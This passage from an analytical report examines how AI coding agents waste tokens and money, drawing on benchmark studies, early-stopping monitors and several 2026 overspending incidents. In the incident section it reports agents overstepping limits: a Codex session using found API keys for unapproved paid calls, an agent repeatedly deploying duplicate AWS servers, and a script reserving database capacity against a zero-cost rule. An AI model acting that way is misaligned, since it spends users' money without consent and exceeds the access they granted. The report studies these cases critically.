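The cost figures cover only model tokens, not the time a command takes or the machine it runs on, so they assign the same cost to a one-second test and a six-minute test that print the same text. The method of Hu and colleagues also leaves out the cost of rewriting the expired cache, so it would count only about two cents of the $0.40 that the six-minute test cost in the earlier example. The low cost share of repeated tests in the first table therefore can't be applied to projects with slow test suites.

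The detectors also miss unnecessary steps that happen only once. Lin and colleagues measured how much tests contribute by comparing runs in which agents could test freely with runs in which the prompt told them not to and the project's dependencies were missing. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, and they were given 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another selection of issues from the same benchmark family.

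| Agent and tasks | Solved with tests | Solved without tests | Tokens saved by the ban | Time saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 64% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 67% | 64% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex, Lite | 73% | 74% | 14% | 8% |
| Codex, Verified | 75% | 73% | 1% | 0% |

When Claude Code was free to run tests, it attempted about nine test runs per task, compared with about three for Codex. None of the differences in success is statistically significant. For Claude Code, the tests and the work that followed from them took up more than half of the tokens and about half of the time, with little measurable benefit. A detector that looks only for repeats would miss most of that use.

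Some of those test runs may still have been worthwhile, because an experiment with 100 tasks per group could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. If tests raise the chance of solving an issue by three points, as the figures for Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified suggest, they are worth running whenever an unsolved issue costs the user more than about 33 times as much as the testing. An important bug would easily meet that threshold. However, the agents' own tests were a weak safeguard. Among the tasks that Claude Code failed both with and without tests, its own tests had passed at least once in 81% of the cases where it ran any after editing. For Codex, the figure was 100%.

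Public benchmarks may also make tests look less useful than they are on private code. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the model Kimi K3 often tried to reproduce a project's original fix from memory. An agent that has seen similar code has less to learn from a test. Lin and colleagues found that the patches with and without tests mostly differed, which is evidence against word-for-word recall, but familiarity with the projects could still help the agent.

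Zeng and colleagues looked for more kinds of waste than repeated actions. They studied six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on coding, customer service and general tool use. A judge model marked about 18% of the output tokens as unnecessary. This figure can't be compared with Hu and colleagues' cost shares, which include input tokens. The largest category was detours, such as following a plausible lead that turned out to be wrong. Zeng and colleagues separate detours from strict waste because an agent may have had good reason to explore. Most of what they found would therefore not count as waste if judged by what the agent knew at the time.

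Their strict category includes a form of repetition that the Purdue detectors don't cover, in which an agent's reasoning restates what is already in its record. To test whether this text was unnecessary, Zeng and colleagues removed it and other padding from Kimi K3's reasoning while the model worked on SWE-bench Verified. The removed text made up 41% of the reasoning, and the success rate barely changed, from 89.0% to 89.5%. Removing all of the reasoning lowered the success rate to 73.0%.

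## Comparing spending across runs, models and unsolvable tasks

Many users don't have labelled steps, only each run's token count, its bill and whether the patch passed. These totals are hard to judge for a single run, because nobody knows how much the agent should have spent on the task. Comparing them across many runs can show whether the agent adjusts its spending to what each task needs. An economical agent should spend little on easy tasks, spend more only where it raises the chance of success, and stop when a task is hopeless.

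Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected data on all of this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They used OpenHands, an open-source harness, to run eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, all released in 2025 or earlier.

### Differences between runs of the same task

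When a model attempted the same task four times, the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme case, token use differed by a factor of 30. Costs varied most on expensive tasks.

A single comparison is almost useless when costs vary this much. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, a twofold gap between the highest and lowest of four runs implies a standard deviation of roughly a third of the typical cost. When two agents each attempt one task once, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference only if one costs at least about 2.5 times as much as the other. Detecting a 10% difference most of the time would require running both agents on about 200 tasks, and more if each agent is cheaper on some kinds of task.

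Bai and colleagues also ranked the four runs of each task by cost and compared their accuracy. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then stopped rising. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark that covers more than bug fixes in a single repository, shows a similar pattern across models and harnesses, with success rising with token use at first, then flattening or falling.

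The more expensive runs also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Some increase is expected, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to repeat actions. But accuracy did not keep rising with the extra steps, which suggests that they were mostly not useful.

These comparisons don't prove that an agent could have saved the extra money without hurting its results. A run that starts with a wrong theory of the bug may take longer and be less likely to succeed, and stopping it sooner would save tokens without producing a correct patch. Other long runs may have succeeded only because the agent kept going. To find out whether extra spending helps, researchers have to vary it deliberately, for instance by changing the model's reasoning setting.

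### Easy and hard tasks

SWE-bench Verified includes expert estimates of how long each task would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with token use and found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

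The weak link between a task's difficulty for developers and an agent's spending is poor evidence of waste, because a task can be easy for a developer and hard for a model, or the reverse. A developer who knows a project may find the faulty line at once, while an agent has to search for it. But an agent may know a well-documented algorithm that a developer would have to look up. Whether models can solve a task at all is a better measure of difficulty for this purpose.

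### Tasks that every model solved or failed

Bai and colleagues therefore picked out 230 tasks that all eight models solved and 100 that all eight failed. The models ranked largely the same by token use in both groups. Across the benchmark, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the 230 solved tasks.

All the models generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 0.5 million more, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more.

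Bai and colleagues conclude that token efficiency is a characteristic of the model. The comparison supports this to a degree, because the tasks, harness and outcome are the same for every model within each group. Harder work therefore can't explain why some models use more tokens on the 230 tasks, and GPT-5's runs show that those tasks could be solved with fewer. The models that used more tokens also worked differently. For Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2, about half of the file views and edits were repeats on the same file.

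However, a shared harness doesn't affect all models equally. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026), which tests agents on writing command-line programs from scratch, ran the same models in both OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent.

| Model | Tokens, OpenHands | Tokens, Mini-SWE-Agent | Cost, OpenHands | Cost, Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 169,000 | 21,000 | $0.53 | $0.09 |
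| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 204,000 | 100,000 | $0.70 | $0.39 |
| GLM-5 | 239,000 | 235,000 | $0.26 | $0.26 |

GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens and GLM-5 the most in both harnesses, but the gap between them varied widely. GLM-5 used 1.4 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 in OpenHands and 11 times as many in Mini-SWE-Agent. In dollars, GPT-5.4 was twice as expensive as GLM-5 in OpenHands and about a third of the price in Mini-SWE-Agent. GPT-5.4 took only 2.3 steps per task in Mini-SWE-Agent, which leaves little room for testing, so its low total there could reflect skipped work as well as efficiency.

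A harness can also change how much an agent spends on tasks it fails. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all the tools of Claude Code and Codex with a single tool for running code. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, Codex became 20% cheaper and Claude Code became 14% more expensive, though the increase was not statistically significant. It came mostly from tasks that Claude Code failed at least once, and it nearly disappeared on tasks Claude Code always solved.

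Reasoning settings are another possible cause. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 attempted 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. It solved 153 for $69 at low effort, 171 for $102 at medium and 171 for $177 at high. It used 74 million tokens at low effort and 49 million at high, so ranking those two settings by tokens would reverse their order by price. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same file can count as more tokens for one model than for another.

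The ranking in the OpenHands data therefore describes each model at one setting in one harness. It is good evidence that the models differ consistently under those conditions, but a user can't assume the same gap in Claude Code or Codex.

### What newer models change

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) reports costs for somewhat newer models running in OpenHands. The tasks are large refactorings, in which the agent restructures code across many files. The last column is cost-of-pass, the average cost per solved task, calculated from the other two columns.

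| Model | Cost per attempt | Tasks solved | Cost-of-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3.60 | 41.2% | $8.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $1.49 | 19.4% | $7.68 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $0.72 | 32.9% | $2.19 |
| GLM-5 | $0.24 | 36.5% | $0.66 |

Each attempt with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost even more, at $4.77, and took 118 steps, yet the model solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.2. This ranking differs from the one in the data of Bai and colleagues, where GPT-5.2 was among the cheapest models and Kimi-K2 was the most expensive. Here GPT-5.2 cost five times as much as Kimi-K2's successor. Part of the reversal comes from the lower per-token prices of openly available models, and part may come from the harder tasks. Manual inspection of the runs also showed that some agents repeatedly made edits and reverted them without extending the fix to more files. Qwen3.5 took the most steps in both harnesses tested, averaging 155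 and 141, and had the lowest success rate in one of them.

More spending seems to help when the task is an open-ended search. In *Active-SWE* (2026), agents look for bugs that nobody has reported. The more expensive models generally found and fixed more bugs. GPT-5.5 cost $22.41 per task, not counting cached tokens, against $0.54 for the small model Qwen3.5-35B. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results and the highest cost. These comparisons are between models, so they don't show whether any one model would do better by spending more.

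Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of that in *TokenEconomizer*. They ran current models on 277 SWE-bench tasks at high, medium and low reasoning effort, and repeated each set-up three times.

| Model and agent | Solved at high effort | Medium: cost | Medium: solved | Low: cost | Low: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 74.7% | −27% | 70.0% | −46% | 65.1% |
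| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.0% | −17% | 72.2% | −31% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 73.8% | −26% | 69.6% | −33% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 80.1% | −29% | 76.7% | −44% | 69.8% |

Extra effort raised the success rate in all four cases. Bai and colleagues found a flat curve among runs at a fixed setting, but this result is stronger evidence because Li and colleagues changed the effort themselves. Suppose a task costs $1 with GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort. Low effort saves $0.44 but lowers the chance of success by 10.3 percentage points, so high effort is worth its price whenever a solved task is worth more than about $4.30. Fixing most real bugs is worth more than that, so the extra spending is not wasteful.

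### What failed runs cost

*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) also compared solved and failed tasks, in an earlier study. It tested five harnesses, each with three small or mid-sized models, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows five of the 15 combinations.

| Harness and model | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | Tokens per failed task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
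| SWE-agent, GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 1,865,000 | 8,867,000 | 4.8 |
| OpenHands, Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 238,000 | 1,068,000 | 4.5 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B | 28% | 383,000 | 519,000 | 1.4 |
| Agentless, GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 54,000 | 58,000 | 1.1 |
| Agentless-Mini, GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 44,000 | 34,000 | 0.8 |

Agentless and Agentless-Mini lead the model through a fixed sequence of requests, about 80 in Agentless and two in Agentless-Mini, so failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. In SWE-agent and OpenHands, the model decides when it has finished, and failed runs can cost much more than successful ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of "futility detection", meaning that the agent doesn't recognise that it is stuck and continues until it reaches an external limit.

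The headline ratio of 4.8 warrants some caution. SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini solved only 10% of 50 tasks, so the average for solved tasks covers just five. Failed tasks are also harder, and even an ideal agent would spend more on them before it had reason to stop. The gap also depends on the spending limit. Fan and colleagues allowed SWE-agent $1 per task, and GPT-4o-mini was so cheap that its failed runs averaged 192 requests.

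Failed runs still account for a disproportionate share of spending with a much stronger model. Li and colleagues examined 60 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The 10 that failed made up 17% of the runs and 32% of the spending, so a failed run cost on average about 2.4 times as much as a successful one. The gap in turns varied by project. On Matplotlib, failed runs took 45 turns and successful ones took 20, while on Sphinx failed runs took 36 and successful ones took 31.

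### Why stopping early is difficult

The rule for running another test also applies to a stuck agent. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of a solution, multiplied by its value, exceeds the cost of the further work. Money already spent doesn't matter. At the cache-read price of Opus 5.5, another 2 million tokens cost about $0.40. If the fix is worth $50, continuing is worthwhile at any chance above 0.8%. On tasks that eight models failed, the chance was probably lower than that, but an agent can't see that the other seven models also failed. Failed runs count as waste only if the agent could have recognised that its chances were this poor.

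Simple warning signs don't predict well which runs will fail. Li and colleagues checked whether each run hit the same error more than once. Of the 60 runs, 45 did, and 9 of those (20%) failed, only slightly above the overall failure rate of 17%. About half of all spending came after the first repeated error, but more than half of that went to runs that later succeeded.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do better. At step 5 and every third step after that, a monitor read the agent's last three actions and their results and estimated the chance of failure. A monitor's score was how often it gave a failing run a higher chance of failure than a successful run with similar spending, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60% on its own runs on SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 75% on those runs. A small untrained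 model did no better than chance, but training it on the outcomes of earlier runs raised its score to about 61% on runs of GPT-5.6 Luna.

This is evidence that agents fail to stop largely because they can't tell that they are failing, rather than because they are indifferent to the cost. An agent can use its full record, not only three steps, so it may recognize failure somewhat better than the monitors do. But Lin and colleagues found that an agent's own tests are often misleading.

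Recognising failure also costs money. As the judge, Opus 5 stopped 32% of the failing Sonnet runs early, but its checks raised the cost per solved task by 35%. The small trained monitor was far cheaper to run. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna but stopped no Sonnet 4.6 runs. On the longer tasks of SWE-bench Pro, it saved 24% and 31% for the two models, but it also stopped 28% of the Luna runs that would have succeeded. The savings may be smaller in practice, because Liang and colleagues priced cached tokens at the full rate.

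Past experience helps more than a simple limit. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a summary of a similar issue it had solved before. After each code change or test run, the agent rated its confidence that the patch was sufficient, and the run ended if the rating passed a threshold. For agents that write several candidate patches, a very low rating also ended the search. The experiments covered three harnesses with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

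| Method | Change in cost | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| EET, average of six set-ups | −32% | +2.7 points |
| Limit on the number of turns, average | −41% | −10.7 points |
| EET in Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini | −28% | 0.0 points |
| The same, early stopping without past experience | −59% | −10.4 points |
| The same, past experience without early stopping | +3% | +0.4 points |

The savings with EET ranged from 19% to 55%, and no set-up lost more than 0.2 points. The last three rows show what each of EET's two parts does. Stopping early produces the savings, and past experience keeps the agent from stopping on tasks it could still solve.

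EET only partly addresses spending on hopeless tasks. It triggered an early stop on about 11% of issues, and in Mini-SWE-Agent it could do so only when the agent was confident of success. Much of its saving therefore comes from ending needless work on patches that were already good. Giving up on low-rated patches is riskier, because 9% to 14% of those rated below 40 out of 100 still passed.

Li and colleagues tried a more cautious approach with current models. When an agent seems stuck, their guard first tells it to try something else, and normally ends the run only if the agent seems stuck again. On its own, the guard cut costs by 7% for Sonnet 5 and 5% for Opus 4.8. The success rate rose by 1.5 percentage points for Sonnet and fell by 1.4 for Opus. Failed runs took a third of the spending in the Opus sample, but only a small part of that seems possible to save without knowing in advance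 which runs will fail.

### How well agents forecast their own use

To compare the cost of two approaches, an agent needs some idea of how many tokens each will use. Bai and colleagues tested whether models can predict this. They gave each model the usual tools and let it explore the repository and run existing tests, but told it to estimate the tokens a full solution would take instead of writing one. The prompt included a worked example, and each model made three forecasts per task.

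The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts account for about 15% of the variation. Input tokens, which make up most of the bill, were harder to predict for every model except Kimi-K2, whose correlation was 0.38.

All eight models also underestimated token use, especially for input tokens, where real use could reach millions and the forecasts were far lower. The example did not cause this. When Bai and colleagues removed it, most models stopped following the instructions, and the two that still followed them, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated even more, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.21. Random differences between runs limit how accurate any forecast can be, but they would not make forecasts consistently too low.

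Forecasting can itself be expensive. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on its estimate and Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third, while Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice the task's cost on theirs.

An agent that underestimates how much compute it uses will overrate long plans, and the harness normally doesn't show it a running total that would correct the mistake. This limits how well it can choose between whole approaches, but it can still avoid rerunning an unchanged test.

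The forecasting prompt also included the statement that "each action you take is somewhat expensive" and an instruction to combine actions where possible. The prompt introduces the model as an OpenHands agent and covers general matters such as file handling and security, so it may be adapted from the harness's standard instructions. If the 16,000 ordinary runs included the same statement, their totals come from agents that had been mildly reminded about cost, and the repeated views and expensive failures occurred despite the reminder.

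## Checking what the agent rented, called and left running

Token counts leave out most of what an agent can spend outside the model. A command that creates a server adds a few dozen tokens to the trajectory, but the server may cost money every hour until somebody deletes it. An auditor therefore has to check the user's cloud account, the bills from other paid services and the scripts the agent wrote, and compare what the agent bought with what the task needed.

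### What to inspect

| Check | Where to look | Sign of excess | Possible good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine size | Load graphs | Peak load far below capacity | The user wants the result sooner or expects growth |
| Resources still running | The account's list of active resources | No jobs or traffic since the session ended | The task was to set up a permanent service |
| Duplicates | The log of created resources, with times | Several copies of the same set-up | The user wanted a backup or a test environment |
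| Database billing mode | The set-up script | Reserved capacity for light use | Traffic is steady and heavy |
| Paid calls | Usage exports for each access key | A free or included route could have done the work | The free route was too slow |
| Estimate or question | The trajectory | The agent neither looked up a price nor asked | The cost was trivial |

The cost of rented machines is the number of machines times the hourly price times the hours they run, so separate mistakes multiply. An agent that picks a machine at four times the necessary hourly price, creates two instead of one, and leaves them running three times as long as needed spends 24 times as much as it had to.

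When an agent has used more compute or money than it needed, checking whether it made an estimate or asked the user a question helps the auditor explain why. If the agent looked up the price and chose an expensive machine anyway, the auditor can judge its reasons. If the trajectory contains no price, the agent probably never compared the options.

### Four cases from 2026

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by network operator Lan Tian (2026), describes an agent that ran up a large bill at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an anonymous developer reports that Codex used a paid service without permission. *AI School Fees* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent's script that reserved far too much database capacity. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor,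 describes a Codex loop that he paid for himself.

| Case | Instruction | What the agent used | Bill | Modest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | Join a network and index it by the following week | Five 48-processor machines and other services, deployed repeatedly | $6,531.30, later reduced to $1,894 | One small server at about $5 a month |
| Codex runner | Keep working until the batch is complete | 1,917 calls to OpenAI's API, plus calls to Google's | About $453, plus an unknown amount to Google | Ask, or wait six days for the subscription limit to reset, for $0 |
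| Cosmos database | Automate the infrastructure, with zero cost required in project documents | 20 containers with their own reserved capacity | Not given | One database with shared capacity, for $0 |
| Codex loop | Revive an earlier project | Repeated reviews of the same data | Just under $500 | Reviewing the data once, at an unknown price |

### Oversized and duplicated servers in the DN42 scan

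DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators for help joining so that it could index the network. Its operator had given it full access to an AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The agent decided to scan at 20 gigabits per second (Gbps). For this, it chose load balancers, small on-demand programs and five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection.

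A useful scan needs far less bandwidth. If each probe takes about 100 bytes, a 0.1 Gbps connection can send 125,000 probes a second, enough to test 1,000 ports on each of 100,000 known addresses in about 13 minutes. If the addresses are unknown, even 20 Gbps is too little. Lan Tian's post includes a scanning calculation for the IPv6 block fd00::/8, which contains 2^120 addresses. Trying them all at 20 Gbps, or 25 million probes a second, would take more than 10^21 years.

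The agent could also have learned from the network that such a fast scan was inappropriate. Lan Tian explains that most DN42 nodes run on small rented servers, and that under the network's policies, members should announce scans, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

The operator later said that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template, a file that lists the resources AWS should create, and so had duplicated the machines and other services. That is a more plausible cause of the bill than the size of the machines. For five machines to cost $6,531.30 in 24 hours, each would have had to cost about $54 an hour, more than three times the $16 that Peng and colleagues assumed for a machine with four high-end graphics processors. An agent can avoid such duplication without knowing any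 prices by listing what is already running before it deploys again.

The evidence for the bill is weak. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells spending controls for agents, notes that the original request and the operator's email about the bill either require a sign-in or are missing from the public archive. The account therefore rests on Lan Tian and the operator's statements. InfoQ relies on the same account, so its article doesn't independently confirm the bill. The operator's email also asked for donations in cryptocurrency, which gave the operator a motive to exaggerate. One DN42 member had suspected a scam from the start because the request didn't read like an agent's work.

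The operator also reported the reduction to $1,894. If that report is accurate, the reduction lowered what the operator paid but not what the agent used, so the original figure is the better measure of the agent's spending.

Some DN42 members also misled the agent on purpose. Lan Tian's post has sections called "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", and another on trying "tarpits", which keep an automated visitor busy with useless material. These sections follow the one on the AWS machines, so the agent had probably chosen the oversized machines before members began to mislead it. The members may still have lengthened the run and added traffic charges. Neither InfoQ nor Kelly breaks down the bill, so their accounts don't show how much the agent would have spent if members had left it alone.

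### Paying without asking

The developer who posted on OpenAI's forum had divided a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions covered by a ChatGPT subscription. The instructions prohibited using the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's API, which the company bills separately. The working folder contained a settings file with API keys for OpenAI and Google, which the developer's own application needed. One session wrote Python programs that used those keys. OpenAI's usage export shows 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, at about 24 cents per request.

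The developer says the agent switched to the API after it reached the subscription's usage limit, but the published excerpts don't establish that order. The code for one of the programs appears at line 1 of the saved session, and the limit message appears at the end, around line 4,434. If the record is chronological, the agent was preparing to use the paid API before that message appeared, perhaps while it still had allowance left. The record seems to begin partway through a file, though, so an earlier limit message could be missing.

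Whether the spending was waste depends on the order of events. If the allowance had already run out, the $453 avoided a six-day wait, since the message said that the subscription would resume on 25 July. Some users would gladly pay for that, so by the cautious standard used earlier the purchase would not be waste. The agent's mistake in that case was not asking the user first. If the agent still had allowance, it paid for work that the subscription could have covered.

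The amount is better documented than in the DN42 case. The developer describes a usage export, invoices and session excerpts, and published some of the screenshots. All of this evidence comes from one person, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed only that the company bills such API calls separately from the subscription. The amount Google charged is unknown because the same key also served the developer's live application.

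Codex's request log listed none of the API calls, because the Python programs made them as separate processes. An auditor who read only that log would have missed the whole expense. The developer found the calls on the billing dashboard. The July bill reached $812.47 even though the account had a $600 monthly spending limit, so an auditor can't assume that a configured limit stops spending.

Albergotti had approved the payment method. His account bought another $5 of credit whenever his balance ran out, and he hadn't limited how often it could do so. After reinstalling the Codex desktop app, he asked it to revive an ambitious project and left for Europe. The agent kept reviewing the same data on a computer he wasn't checking, and on some days OpenAI charged him more than 20 times.

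This resembles the repeated reading in the run logs, but on a larger scale. Codex's explanation to Albergotti was that the agent had taken the prompt Codex wrote for it "too literally". A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and the article includes no log. It also doesn't give the cost of reviewing the data once, so the excess cost is unknown.

### Reserved capacity in a free database

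The database case involved Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database. It measures capacity in request units per second (RU/s), and the free tier includes 1,000. Khan asked an agent to automate his application's infrastructure. The agent wrote a script that reserved 400 RU/s for each of ten containers, which hold the database's records, and did so for both a production and a development database:

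2 databases × 10 containers × 400 RU/s = 8,000 RU/s

The containers could have shared 400 RU/s for free. Whether they share throughput depends on whether the script sets it on the database or on each container, so a reviewer can find the problem before anything is billed. The development database was also unnecessary, because developers can run a free Cosmos DB emulator on their own machines. Khan later ran the application on one production database with 600 shared RU/s, which supports his view that it didn't need the larger amount.

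Khan doesn't say how much he paid. He assumes a rate of $0.008 an hour per container, which would come to about $58 for 20 containers over the 15 days before he found the problem. But Azure normally charges that rate per 100 RU/s, which would bring the cost to about $200 after the free allowance.

He also describes an incident in which the agent restored code for a cloud development database three days after he had removed it. This is weaker evidence of overspending, because his summary lists it as a risk of another 400 RU/s, not as capacity that Azure had billed.

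Khan reconstructed both incidents from the history of code changes. That history is good evidence of what the agent wrote, but it doesn't show who ran the script or which documents the agent had read. He believes the agent had read the project's rules, which required zero cost. If so, the case doesn't test whether an agent saves money unasked, because this one had been told to spend nothing and overspent anyway.

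### What such cases can prove

These cases are evidence that agents sometimes spend hundreds or thousands of dollars that a cheaper alternative would have saved. We can't estimate how often this happens from them, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended with a normal bill. If ten cases became public, the rate would be one in 1,000 if there were 10,000 sessions and one in a million if there were ten million.

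Published cases also over-represent disasters. People write about a $6,531 bill from a hobby project, but few would write about an agent that chose the right server. Moderate waste, such as renting a $20-a-month server where a $10 one would do, is also likely to go unreported, although many such choices could cost more in total than a few disasters. The cases therefore can't show whether agents overspend on infrastructure more often than human developers do.

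The Codex runner case is the most relevant to unprompted behaviour, because the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited paid API calls. The DN42 case is harder to judge because the operator's full instructions are not public. The developer in the Codex runner case also recalls that Claude Code had always asked before spending money or had found a free way, but this is one person's recollection, not a controlled comparison.

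Bills caused by stolen access keys aren't evidence of how coding agents spend users' money. InfoQ reports the DN42 case together with a $14,000 charge to a three-person agency whose normal AWS bill was $10 to $15 a month. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The agency had weak security, but no coding agent working for it incurred the charge.

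### Why the bill comes too late

An agent usually learns that a test has failed within seconds or minutes, but a new charge can take much longer to appear on a cloud bill. AWS updates the information in its Budgets service at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, according to the AWS documentation that Kelly quotes. AWS may update the billing data that Budgets uses only once a day. If an agent starts a machine and checks the account's spending an hour later, the new charge may not be there.

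In the DN42 case, $6,531.30 spread evenly over 24 hours is about $272 an hour, so $2,200 to $3,300 could build up between two updates. By the time the charge appears, the agent may already have finished its session.

Because of this delay, an agent may not know the exact bill, but it can still estimate it. Before renting anything, an agent with internet access can look up the hourly price and multiply it by the number of machines and the expected hours. It can list the running machines at any time and shut them down when the work is finished. Traffic charges are harder to predict because they depend on use.

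The Codex runner had even better information. API responses normally include token counts, so its programs could have added up the cost as they ran and stopped at a set amount. The developer's report doesn't mention such a limit.

Auditors can check what an agent rented before the bill arrives, because CloudTrail, the AWS log of account activity, records the creation of a machine within minutes. AWS customers can also set quotas and permission rules that immediately reject requests for expensive machines. The agent can respond to a rejection, but these limits make its habits harder to judge, because a low bill may be due to the limits rather than the agent's choice.

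### What infrastructure benchmarks score

Benchmarks could measure how often agents overspend, which individual cases can't show. Agents often set up cloud resources by writing infrastructure as code, files that describe the machines, databases and connections to create. Terraform is a widely used tool for this. A benchmark could give many agents the same requests and compare the prices of the resources their files describe, but the benchmarks examined here don't score price.

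*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested models on IaC-Eval v2, a set of 186 Terraform tasks for AWS. Each answer had to pass three checks. Terraform validated the file, then produced a plan of the resources it would create, and a policy program checked whether the plan matched the task's intent. Without access to documentation, GPT-5.4 passed all three on its first attempt in 62.4% of the tasks. None of the checks compared prices, so an agent could pass with a far larger machine than necessary if the policy didn't specify the size.

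Jouini also describes IaCGen, a benchmark that focuses on whether CloudFormation templates can be deployed. The DN42 agent's template was evidently deployable, since the agent deployed it many times.

*Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 Terraform tasks with deliberately vague requests, such as a user saying that the database is slow for people in other regions. The agent can ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions before it writes the configuration. The benchmark then scores the result against a reference configuration, checking how well the resources and their connections match and whether the settings are exactly the same.

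This scoring can't distinguish thrift from waste. If the reference uses a medium-sized machine, a small one and a huge one both count as wrong settings. The reference also may not be the cheapest configuration that would satisfy the request. The method that Yang and colleagues propose for choosing questions ignores price too. It generates several possible configurations and selects a question about a point on which they are evenly divided, so the user could be asked about a setting that costs nothing and not about an expensive one.

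Their paper explains why infrastructure is hard for agents. With ordinary code, an agent can run tests and correct its mistakes. Testing infrastructure properly means creating real resources, which is slow and costs money. The free checks catch few mistakes. About 90% of the generated configurations passed Terraform's validation, whether or not they matched what the user wanted. An agent therefore has to get most decisions right before it sees any result.

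Price is one of the few consequences that can be checked before anything is created. A price estimator can read a Terraform plan and calculate the cost of its resources from their list prices. Adding one to these benchmarks would show how much more each model's configuration costs than the cheapest one that passes the same checks. It would catch oversized machines and reserved database capacity, but it would miss charges that depend on traffic and machines that an agent creates twice or leaves running.

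## Checking how efficiently the delivered code runs

A price estimator can check the machines that an agent's files request, but how many machines a service needs also depends on its code. If a function takes twice as long as necessary, the user pays for the extra processor time whenever it runs. *EffiPair* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up generated code, notes that small inefficiencies add up when code runs repeatedly or becomes part of a larger system. For a program on a rented machine:

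Extra cost per year = runs per year × extra seconds per run × price per second

Ordinary tests rarely reveal inefficient code. They check whether the code returns the right answer, usually on a handful of records, where slow and fast versions both finish quickly. A judge therefore has to run the delivered code on larger inputs and count its calls to paid services.

### Comparing every pair of records

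Suppose a user asks for a function that finds duplicate records. One version compares every pair of records, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n records. Another goes through the list once and keeps the records it has seen in a hash set, where checking for an item takes about the same time however many items the set holds. The table assumes 20 million comparisons or 10 million hash-set checks per second.

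| Records | Pairs to compare | Time, all pairs | Time, hash set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.025 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 2.5 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 250 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 6.9 hours | 0.1 seconds |

On a machine that costs $0.10 an hour, one slow run on 100,000 records costs less than a cent. If a web service checks 1,000 uploads of that size a day, the slow version needs 69 hours of computing a day, which takes three machines and costs about $2,500 a year. The version that uses a hash set does the same work in ten seconds a day.

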